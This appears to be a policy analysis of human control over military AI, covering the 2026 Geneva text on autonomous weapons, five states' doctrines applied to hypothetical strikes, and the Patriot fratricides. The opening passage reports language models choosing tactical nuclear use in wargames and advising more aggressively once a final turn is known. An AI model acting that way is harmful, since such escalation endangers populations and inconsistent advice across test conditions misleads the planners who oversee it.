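These results are alarming but easy to overstate. With only 21 games, the true rate of tactical nuclear use under the same rules could be as low as about 76 percent, even if the games were independent. More importantly, the rules offered many nuclear options and rewarded winning, and a model playing a game has no population to protect. Human players also behave more boldly in games than they would in office. Without human teams playing under the same rules, the experiment cannot show that the models were more reckless than people. Newer models have since replaced all three and may play differently.

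The finding about deadlines is more useful because it compares the same model under different conditions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known final turn. A planning staff that tested a model only in exercises without a deadline could therefore conclude that it gives cautious advice, then receive very different advice when missiles are 20 minutes from impact.

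No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and every promise quoted above would forbid it. The Biden-Xi statement does allow a model to draft the options or forecast the enemy's reply without any human check, because a person still makes the decision. The 2022 American, British and French wording requires human involvement if that work is critical to the decision, but an officer who has a few minutes to review a ranked list can do little more than pass it on.

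## The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

A text on autonomous weapons has the support of all five governments, but no text on nuclear decisions does. In September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a non-binding set of elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Each element is a definition, prohibition or measure that states could later put into a treaty, a political declaration or a manual. The group decides by consensus, so any of the five governments could have blocked the elements.

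The group met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. On the last evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets delegates work past midnight under the same date. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th. The ambassador presented the result a week later to the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

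Much of what outsiders know about the last week comes from the UN's automatic transcripts, which are unofficial and contain errors. One transcript quotes In den Bosch as praising "a requirement of controlling human judgment". He almost certainly said "control and human judgment", the phrase delegates had argued over all week.

### A definition based on capability

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the elements cover. Its main idea was already in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft. That draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the target parameters beforehand.

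Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the final wording. According to the United Nations transcript, he stressed the words "is capable of" and explained that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. Some delegations had proposed definitions based on purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt them. A gun that its crew normally aims by hand would therefore meet the definition if it also has a mode in which it finds and shoots targets by itself.

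He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The weapon is covered if they give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects belong to that class and which to attack. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

The exception is harder to apply to a munition that can do both. If the classification depends on what the munition is capable of, it seems to remain an autonomous weapon even when an officer sends it against one known formation. The chair asked delegates to read the two sentences "together and consistently", but this does not resolve the question.

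Several governments accepted a broader description than their own. China would ban only weapons that have all five characteristics it lists, and Russia's definition leaves out munitions. In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected a definition proposed by a House of Lords committee, partly because it was based on what a system could do and ignored the controls on it. Paragraph 25 does the same, yet the British delegation warmly welcomed the report. This committed Britain to little, because weapons that fall under paragraph 25 are not automatically forbidden and states can change the description later. The paragraph does not cover software that proposes targets to a person who then decides.

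The chair's explanations are in the meeting record but not in the report. When he invited comments on them, only Turkey spoke, and it discussed other paragraphs. Colombia and Ireland have since treated the explanations as part of the outcome. A government that dislikes the explanations could answer that it adopted only the report.

### Prohibitions that fell away

In December the draft contained several prohibitions. Two repeated existing law by banning attacks on civilians and the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. A third would have forbidden states to use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

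This third prohibition was the most useful because it addressed the unpredictability that sets autonomous weapons apart, but states did not keep it. Brazil complained that the report does not recognise the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and the ICRC also said that states had not retained a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. A commander who releases an erratic drone over a town still has to obey the rule of precautions, but a military lawyer who wants to stop the commander can no longer cite a sentence in the Geneva text that covers the case directly.

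In den Bosch himself removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand, among others, regretted the removal. His reasoning makes sense for a document that is not a treaty, but as a result the elements do not cover building or selling such weapons.

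The ICRC had wanted the text to go further. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature". That rule would exclude a school bus that is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. The December draft limited autonomous weapons to "military objects", which could include the bus. Another version of the draft had included the words "by nature", and on 1 September the ICRC asked states to restore them, which they appear not to have done.

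### Control, judgment or care

The longest dispute was over the human role. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", already a concession by states such as Belgium that had started from "meaningful human control".

At the March 2026 session the United States rejected the term "human control" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this wording would not protect civilians or uphold the law. Varella connects the refusal with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic at the time. But the United States had preferred "judgment" to "control" since at least 2018, so the dispute probably explains little.

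In September, Pakistan gave the best explanation of what was wrong with "care". In the United Nations transcript, its delegate describes care as a standard of conduct and capacity as an ability to act. A diligent commander would meet a rule that required only care, whatever the weapon was able to do afterwards. To meet a rule that required capacity, the commander would also need some means of making the weapon follow the decision.

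By then the chair had offered a compromise that reversed the order of the words, to "control and human judgment". Britain supported it. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, alongside limits built into the weapon and rules about where and how forces use it. In this view, the legal judgment has to stay human, and the controls, such as a boundary programmed into a drone, put that judgment into effect.

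Israel supported the new order for a different reason. It feared that readers would take "human judgment and control" to mean "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". It wanted design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon to count as ways of exercising judgment. It also asked the chair to delete a clause requiring people to determine, from the expected effects of the attack, that using the weapon would comply with the law. Israel argued that the law prescribes the outcome, not how a military reaches it. This argument is surprising because Israel defends its own strikes in Gaza by pointing to a process in which people assess every target.

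The opponents were worried that the word "human" was missing before "control". Pakistan warned that "control" alone could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Norway was very sceptical but said it could accept the new order if the rest of the text made clear what human control involves.

China also preferred the old word order. It wanted human control to be the core of the provision because it sees judgment as embedded in people's control over weapons. It also wanted to keep a sentence clarifying that this does not mean constant control. China therefore sided with Pakistan and the African states in the debate over "judgment" and "control", but it objected to most of the details of what control would require in practice.

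Ireland tried to resolve the dispute by adding that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the sentence did not demand constant control, only that someone be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon if the law requires one during an operation. Norway's reading is sensible, but Finland's concern about the wording is fair, since "throughout" suggests more than that.

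The adopted report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Italy said afterwards that the report recognises that people can exercise both directly or indirectly. The American word "care" did not replace "control", but indirect control includes setting limits before launch and then letting the weapon work within them, which all five governments already allow.

States also narrowed the body of law that control and judgment are meant to uphold. The December draft referred to international law, "in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch writes that the final version covers only IHL, but Brazil and In den Bosch both describe the law it covers as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had proposed. Norway understood that phrase to include human rights law wherever it applies in war, so the change may matter less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

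### The measures one by one

The draft that delegates debated on 1 September listed measures for putting control and judgment into practice.

Militaries would operate the weapon within a **responsible chain of command**, and a human would assess the legal obligations. China objected that "responsible" is subjective and that countries cannot have a uniform standard for it, but offered to be flexible. The United States accepted the measure and wanted a separate assessment of expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage.

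**Limits on the effects.** Those responsible for using the weapon would limit the types of target, the duration and the area. The December draft had also mentioned the number of attacks the weapon could make by itself, but the chair removed this, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. A weapon that has to stop after three attacks and wait for new authorisation is easier to keep within its commander's intentions than one that can carry on until it runs out of ammunition. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of target, because it found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive. The United States wanted stricter wording on one point. The draft required only that people "can" limit the effects, and the American delegate pointed out that the law requires them to do so.

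The December draft would have prohibited a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human approval, including by learning during the operation. Israel replied that such changes can be lawful within limits that people set in advance. China feared that the rule would amount to constant control, and the United States called it problematic in practice and in law. Belgium supported the rule but pointed out that it would let an employee of the manufacturer approve the change.

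China's objection is odd, because it says it wants to ban weapons that learn beyond what people expect. Turkey was still commenting on this measure on the last evening, but France and Norway later listed it among the things missing from the report, so it seems to have been dropped in the final hours.

**Deactivation.** The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in a timely manner, or that destroy or disable themselves. The United States objected to "timely" because the law sets no time limits on weapons. Borrowing from the CCW's protocol on mines, it proposed deactivation where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. It also suggested adding a measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" where feasible. China proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". This is clearly weaker than China's 2022 paper,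 which described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Egypt and the ICRC thought that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. The ICRC added that the draft set no maximum area or time, so it could hardly be weakened further. Israel, Canada and Australia regarded the measures as examples from which a state could choose. The United States took a middle position, considering three things always necessary (the chain of command, the assessment of effects and measures to limit civilian harm) and the rest only where feasible. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence as clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped to win consensus, but it leaves unclear whether, for example, a drone must have an abort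 function.

Other elements, such as measures against bias, concern the preparation of weapons and the people who use them. This wording also became weaker. The December wording required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. The chair changed this because understanding is hard to guarantee, and the report now requires that the use and effects "can be understood". A state might meet that requirement by providing a clear manual, even if nobody has read it.

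Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said all earlier versions had contained such language, but the December draft does not include these words. Ireland traces most of them to a version of 5 June 2026. Russia had rejected all four terms in 2025. Britain was willing to keep some of them, with the qualifier "sufficiently", but preferred to refer only to explainability. It found "traceable" confusing because engineers use it to mean reconstructing how a system reached an output, not finding the person responsible.

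| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Weapon changes its own mission | Not significantly, unless a human intervenes | Removed |
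| Legal review after a modification | States should review significant changes | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures apply here as well as to use | References removed |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The US delegate said on 3 September that the text had to state legal principles correctly and mark what was not law, because the states present belong to different treaties. That is a fair demand and can explain the cautious wording on legal reviews. It is a weaker reason for dropping a practical measure such as a limit on weapons that rewrite their own missions, because the text could have recommended it without calling it law.

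### Turkey's recorded reading

Before the adoption, Turkey put its interpretation on record and asked the UN to publish it. It reads "must" in the text as referring only to obligations each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews gives it any new duty, or that the text reflects customary law. It reads "control and human judgment" as creating no new legal standard and requiring no "constant direct human control". It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

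Turkey was unusually thorough, but several of the five countries would probably give a similar reading. Like Turkey, the United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol. Israel had told the group that control and judgment are possible means of complying with a legal rule, not a rule in themselves, and Australia, which is a party to the protocol, said much the same. If enough governments read the elements this way, the text mainly gives them shared terms for duties they already had.

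The agreement has some value, because for more than a decade states could not agree on which weapons they were discussing. The ICRC had hoped for specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons. It called the report "a missed opportunity" but said "it is far from a dead end".

### The Review Conference and the UN votes

The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states wanted to start negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Ireland said that merely renewing the old mandate would "run counter to the needs of the moment". Panama suggested that states meet for no more than five days if they only wanted to repeat the same discussions.

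None of the five governments called for a binding treaty when they discussed the next step in September:

- The United States wanted a mandate of several years with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.
- China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and supported the development of rules within the CCW, without specifying their form.
- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It repeated that each state should choose its own forms of control.
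- Israel was ready to continue the discussion and stressed that the report does not prejudge what comes of it.
- The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that builds on the results and keeps the consensus.

Singapore made the strongest case for patience, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed outside it. But those states can use the same argument indefinitely, since they decide whether to join.

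The experts' report leaves the legal form of any instrument open. The Review Conference was to decide the next mandate by consensus, so any of the five governments could block the majority from opening negotiations there.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which is one reason Russia calls discussions outside the CCW counterproductive. On 1 December 2025 the assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It affirms that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside the UN Charter and IHL, which is more explicit than anything the experts agreed on nine months later. Russia and the United States voted against it, and Russia had also voted against the resolutions of the two previous years.

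## Three engagements judged under the five doctrines

The five governments describe human control in such different words that comparing their texts is of limited use. Their disagreements are easier to see when each doctrine is applied to the same cases. Diplomats have tried something similar, and UNODA lists four workshops during the September 2026 session in Geneva at which delegates could apply the law to realistic scenarios. The three engagements below are hypothetical.

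1. The radar hunt. An officer launches a loitering munition over a square of 20 by 20 kilometres, or 400 square kilometres. It searches for an hour and strikes any air-defence radar it finds. The operator can abort the attack only while the radio link holds.
2. The target list. Software proposes 100 people a day as targets. An officer approves each of them in 20 seconds, about 33 minutes of human attention in all, and nobody else checks the names. Aircraft then attack with guided bombs.
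3. The ship's gun. A warship's defence gun fires at incoming missiles on its own while a sailor watches and can stop it.

IHL applies to all three engagements, so "allowed" in the table means only that the state's published position does not rule the engagement out. Israel objected to this kind of exercise in its 2024 submission to the UN, arguing that nobody should discuss a weapon's legality from its capabilities alone, without the operational context and the human input. The objection is reasonable, so the cases specify what people do, and the table notes where the context would change the answer.

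| State | Radar hunt | Target list | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Covered. Allowed after senior review, because the officer chose a class of target and not a specific group | Apparently not covered, because the software is not a weapon. Not ruled out | Covered. Allowed without senior review, because a sailor supervises it and it fires only at objects |
| China | Covered. Allowed while the link holds. **No published answer** once it fails, because nobody can suspend the weapon | Not covered, because software carries no lethal payload. **No published answer** | Covered, unless China calls it automatic. Allowed, because the sailor can stop it |
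| Russia | Probably outside the definition, as a munition. Probably allowed, because limits on target, area and time count as control | Outside the definition. **No published answer** on how to check a target | Outside the definition, because a sailor supervises it. Allowed |
| Israel | Covered by general statements only. Allowed if lawful, because a person sets the area and time | Covered by the military's targeting procedure. Not allowed, because no analyst examined the sources | Covered by general statements only. Allowed if lawful |
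| United Kingdom | Covered. Probably allowed over open sea. **No published answer** for a town | Covered by JSP 936. **No published answer** on how long a check must take | Covered. Allowed, because it resembles the ministry's own example |

The American answers follow the January 2023 directive, which the Pentagon may have replaced. The Chinese and Russian answers come from papers that were written for other governments and do not bind officers. The only clear no among the fifteen answers comes from Israel, where an intelligence officer told reporters he had spent about 20 seconds on each name.

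### The ship's gun

All five states allow the gun. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so requiring a person to approve each shot would leave the ship undefended.

The sailor controls the gun's mode of operation. The Department of Defense defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In seven seconds the sailor cannot study each missile, but can switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter approaches or when the radar starts to show missiles that are not there. This control depends on the sailor noticing the problem early.

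The Congressional Research Service (2026) classifies supervised weapons separately from autonomous ones. The directive classifies them as autonomous, so a gun like this one needs an exemption to skip the senior review. The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to have staff document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

### The radar hunt

The American, Israeli and Russian positions all give great weight to the limits the officer sets before launch. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force* (2019), Asaf Segev of the Israeli foreign ministry told the Geneva talks that the person who decides to use the weapon is responsible for its lawful use and should, if the law requires it, restrict the weapon to a specific perimeter or a limited time. The 400 square kilometres and the hour are limits of this kind, but Segev did not say how an officer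 should tell whether such limits are tight enough.

They may not be. A truck-mounted radar moving at 40 kilometres an hour could cross the whole square in 30 minutes, so it might have parked beside a clinic since the officer last saw an image of it. The expert panel iPRAW told the Geneva talks in 2019 that limits on area and time can reduce the harm from a weapon's autonomous functions but do not make the system itself more predictable. A smaller square would be less likely to contain a clinic, but it would not help the munition recognise one.

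The doctrines differ more over what happens when the link fails. The American duty to break off an attack depends on the intended time and area, so losing the link does not by itself trigger it. If the munition uses AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles also require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A strict reviewer could read this as requiring a device that shuts the munition down when it loses contact, while a lenient one could accept the one-hour limit. A munition that only compares signals with a stored library might not count as AI.

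Under China's position, the munition is acceptable as long as the operator can suspend it. Once jamming cuts the link, it belongs to neither of China's two classes. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that in practice the Chinese position is closer to supervision "on the loop" than to human approval of every target. That describes the flight well until the jamming starts. After that nobody is supervising the munition, yet the Chinese proposal would still not prohibit the attack.

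Mako reads the Russian position in a similar way. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia argues that commanders can keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without being in the loop for every engagement. The radar hunt meets the planning condition for the full hour, but commanders can abort it only until the link fails. Russia could still say that each state chooses its own form of control, so losing the ability to abort would not necessarily make the engagement unacceptable under its doctrine.

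Under British doctrine, limits set in advance are probably enough if the square is over open sea, but the Ministry of Defence has not published what more it would expect if the square is over a town.

### The target list

The Pentagon's directive barely covers the target list. Even if engineers built the ranking software into the aircraft, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review, because an officer approves each target. The ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in 2020 are broad enough to cover targeting software. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" but set no minimum time for reviewing a target and no minimum number of sources.

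Russia's and China's papers are no more help to that officer. Russia's position since 2025 could cover a targeting computer, but it lets each state decide how to exercise control. China's 2022 paper deals only with weapons platforms.

Britain's JSP 936 does cover the software, and recommends that an expert check its output before a risky decision. The directive leaves the ministry's own staff to decide whether 20 seconds is enough for a check, and one could argue that it is not.

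Israel is the exception, because the invented engagement has one officer and no analyst who examines the sources first, which breaks the procedure that the Israeli military describes. If an analyst had already spent an hour on every file, the engagement could comply with the same 20 seconds. In 2025 Israel also told the UN that senior officials should oversee military AI in "high-consequence applications", including ones that are not weapons. A list of 100 people to kill surely counts, though the statement does not specify what that oversight should involve.

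Spending more time on each name would not take many more officers. At ten minutes per person, checking 100 names a day would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, or roughly two officers working full time. If one name in ten were wrong, about the rate Israeli officers reported for Lavender's early output, the list would contain ten people a day who should not be on it. Two extra officers would not find all of them, but an army that can fly 100 strikes a day can spare two officers to check.

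### Does any definition cover the target list?

Software like this may fall outside every definition of an autonomous weapon, even though a person spends so little time on each target, and the wording of the definitions mostly supports that reading. Aurel Sari, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that choosing targets with no person involved is the "definitional core" of such a weapon. The American definition and the Geneva text both depend on the absence of human intervention, and an officer who approves a name has intervened, however briefly. Russia's definition excludes systems in which an operator takes any part, and China's starts from a weapons platform. Israel and Britain have no public definition that could cover the list.

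The weapon is not autonomous under the American definition, which requires it to select targets and also be able to attack them without further operator input. Here, the officer must approve the strike before any bombs are dropped. The software does arguably select the targets, because the American glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and putting a name on the list may meet that definition. On that reading, the officer only ratifies the software's selection.

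S. 4697, a US Senate bill, defines an autonomous weapon more widely, as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. The word "or" could bring in many weapons that the Pentagon now calls semi-autonomous. But the definition still begins with "a weapon system", so it probably excludes software at a headquarters.

The Geneva text could cover the target list if an army connected the software directly to armed drones and made the officer's approval a setting that staff could switch off. The connected network could then identify, select and attack people by itself. Under the chair's capability test, recorded in the United Nations transcript, it would be an autonomous weapon even when an officer approved every name. The gap in the definitions is therefore widest for software that is separate from the weapon. It narrows as armies link the two, which Britain plans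 to do in its digital targeting web.

Measured against what the decision requires, 20 seconds with no earlier check is the least human judgment in any of the three cases. The officer behind the radar hunt spends even less time, none, on the individual radar. But air-defence radars are military by nature, so an officer can decide before launch that any of them is a proper target and then worry mainly about what stands next to it. Nobody can make that decision in advance about 100 people in a city, because each of them is a lawful target only if he has done something or holds a role that makes him one, and establishing that takes evidence about him in particular.

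### Where the doctrines diverge

The doctrines differ first in what they cover, and this produces the largest differences in the table. Britain and Israel have published rules that apply to targeting software. The American directive, the Chinese ban and the Russian definition all start from weapons, but their exclusions differ. The American directive excludes headquarters software, the Russian definition excludes munitions, and the Chinese ban excludes nearly everything that a commander can stop. Chinese delegates do not accept that their ban is narrow. In interviews quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they said that technology could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may be right about the technology, but the radar hunt would still be legal under their ban.

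The states also disagree about when the human has to act. All five accept human judgment before launch, and China adds that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Russia wants deactivation to be possible but allows other forms of control. Requiring control during the attack does not always protect civilians better, because a live operator can prevent an accident but may also intend the harm. The Lieber Institute's article on Russia describes drones on fibre-optic cables, whose operators see the target and can abort the attack until the end, and reports that Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in 2025.

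No state sets a fixed minimum for the human role, such as a number of seconds per target or a maximum search area, that would decide all three cases. The American and British standards vary with the circumstances by design, and Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for leaving the wording of its standard as ambiguous in 2023 as it was in 2012. Israel comes closest to a fixed minimum with the steps of its targeting procedure, but it wrote in its 2024 submission that human control is "not an end in and of itself" and that international law does not require it for the use of weapons. Its military can therefore shorten the procedure without, in Israel's view, departing from any international standard of control.

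A minimum of even 20 seconds would make the ship's gun useless, which is a good reason to set different minimums for different engagements, but not to have none. A state could exempt defence against missiles and still require ten minutes and two independent sources before an attack on a person at home. Austria warned in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. In the target list column, for example, two states do not cover the practice, one forbids it, and the other two states' answers are hard to find.

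Only the United States clearly applies different rules to people and objects as targets, by limiting its defensive exemptions to objects. China asked the Geneva talks in 2022 to distinguish anti-personnel from anti-equipment weapons, and offensive from defensive ones, but did not propose separate rules for them. The UN Secretary-General has gone much further, calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). None of the five governments has prohibited such targeting.

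The line between targeting objects and targeting people is also less clear than it sounds. In the first engagement, the munition targets a radar but will probably kill its crew. A ban on autonomous attacks against humans would not protect the people on the target list, because an officer approves each name.

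## Whether the stated commitments are sincere

A promise of human control reassures voters and allies, and a government can make one without meaning it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a claim more credible. They can tie their hands, by committing themselves so publicly that breaking their word would lose them support at home, or sink costs, by paying in advance for something such as mobilising troops. Either signal is informative because a leader who was bluffing would be less willing to risk that support or spend that money.

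Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats tied hands as a commitment and sunk costs as a signal, and notes that scholars had often confused the two. A defence ministry that sinks a lot of money into testing probably cares about control today, but the next minister can cancel the tests more easily than undo a statute.

### Five tests

A state that sincerely wants human control should say the same thing at home and abroad, adopt rules that are hard to reverse, pay for testing and training, give up some useful weapons, and punish people who break the rules. In the table, "strong" means outsiders can examine substantial evidence. "Weak" means the evidence is partial, contradictory, or based on an official's word. "Absent" means nothing relevant is publicly known.

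| Test | United States | China | Russia | Israel | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message at home and abroad | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Rules that are hard to reverse | Weak | Absent | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| Testing and training | Strong | Absent | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Giving up useful weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Punishing breaches | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

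The five states differ in how closely their statements at home match their diplomacy. The United States asks for "judgment" both in its directive and in Geneva, although a Pentagon official made its position less clear in June 2026 by claiming that an operator is always in the loop. Britain's directive and diplomats both accept limits set before launch as human involvement. Chinese diplomats and PLA Daily both say that people must stay in charge, but no published order shows what officers have to do. Russia's diplomats endorse human control, while a defence official at home looks forward to a "war of machines". Israel opposed a Geneva clause that required the kind of legal assessment that is mandatory under its own procedure.

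The British grade may not last. By June 2026 some officials wanted to make human involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop". Making all human involvement optional would be a real change from the 2022 policy. But that policy does not require humans to always choose the targets, although the newspaper presented the proposal as a challenge to such a rule. The policy also already allowed weapons to strike without human approval of each strike, so the prospect of such weapons in the June investment plan is not the major shift that MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* describes.

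One sign of sincerity is whether a country's rules are hard to reverse. Congress has legislated on waivers and on carrying out nuclear orders, but the Pentagon can rewrite the rest of its policy alone. Britain and Israel rely on internal orders, which are easy to change. The Israeli military's former legal adviser Tal Mimran told reporters that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, according to the NZ Herald. Officers described far higher limits in the Gaza war, even for junior militants. The military says its assessments follow the law. China and Russia have published no domestic rule that requires human control. They and Britain have a treaty duty to review new weapons, but that duty does not require human control either.

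James Cartlidge, then a British defence minister, repeated the pledge against fully autonomous weapons in the Commons, Forces News reported. The government refuses to define the term, so members of parliament cannot easily show that it has broken the pledge, and the pledge constrains ministers less than a promise to parliament should.

**Testing and training.** The United States requires realistic tests and has an office to oversee them, although the 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding. Britain has appointed officers responsible for AI ethics, and the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* describes their work, but such oversight costs much less than a test range. Israel's army checked a sample of the names its Lavender software produced, then reportedly used the good result as a reason to stop checking. Russia lists testing and training among its means of control but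 shows no results, and China has published no test results.

None of the five governments has given up a useful weapon. Even China's proposed ban covers only weapons with five specified characteristics, which few commanders would want. This does not prove that any of the five is insincere, because a government that believes a search area and a time limit provide enough control has no reason to scrap a weapon like Israel's radar-hunting Harpy.

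**Punishment.** A US Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer after one of the Patriot shootdowns described below. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, the Trump administration first blamed Iran for the strike on the girls' school in Minab, without offering evidence, and then said it was investigating. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people. China's Communist Party has expelled senior officers, but none is known to have been expelled for leaving too much to a machine. Russia holds the official who orders an attack responsible, but no official is known to have been held responsible for an attack by an autonomous drone. Nobody is publicly known to have been punished for the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described. Britain's directive sets no penalty.

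These grades measure how much each state has put into its own promise, which may be modest. Russia, for example, could sincerely keep its promise and still launch a drone that nobody can stop.

### How the Patriot crews lost control

A military can want control and still fail to achieve it. The US Army did not want its Patriot air-defence batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but it happened twice. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains how this happened.

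The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly jets to confuse with the target. The Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies. In the first 30 days of the Iraq war, its crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles, more than the number of real attacks.

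On 23 March 2003 an air-defence battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for self-defence allowed the battery to fire, and it did, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before any shot.

The second look also failed, after electromagnetic interference made a radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, not to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

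The Army board recommended the reprimand because it thought this officer should have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to how the military buys and develops software. Punishing an operator shows that someone takes the rule seriously, but it is also easier than fixing the training or the software, so it is ambiguous evidence of sincerity.

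Hawley had warned the Army about the Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. But after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied on the Patriot more and gave its crews less training. After 2003, the Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system, but did not lengthen their training much. A Pentagon requirement for "positive human control" had been in force for about 20 years when Hawley wrote. In his experience, it often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

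### How officers treat a machine's advice

Recent experiments suggest that soldiers do not simply obey software. *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a military targeting system. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians would probably die. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

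*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that more detailed information about the target removed the difference, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) cautioned that people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. The comparison is also narrow, because an officer could distrust software more than a human analyst and still approve proposals from both after 20 seconds. And explanations that make officers less averse to software could lead them to approve more strikes, whether or not those strikes should be approved.

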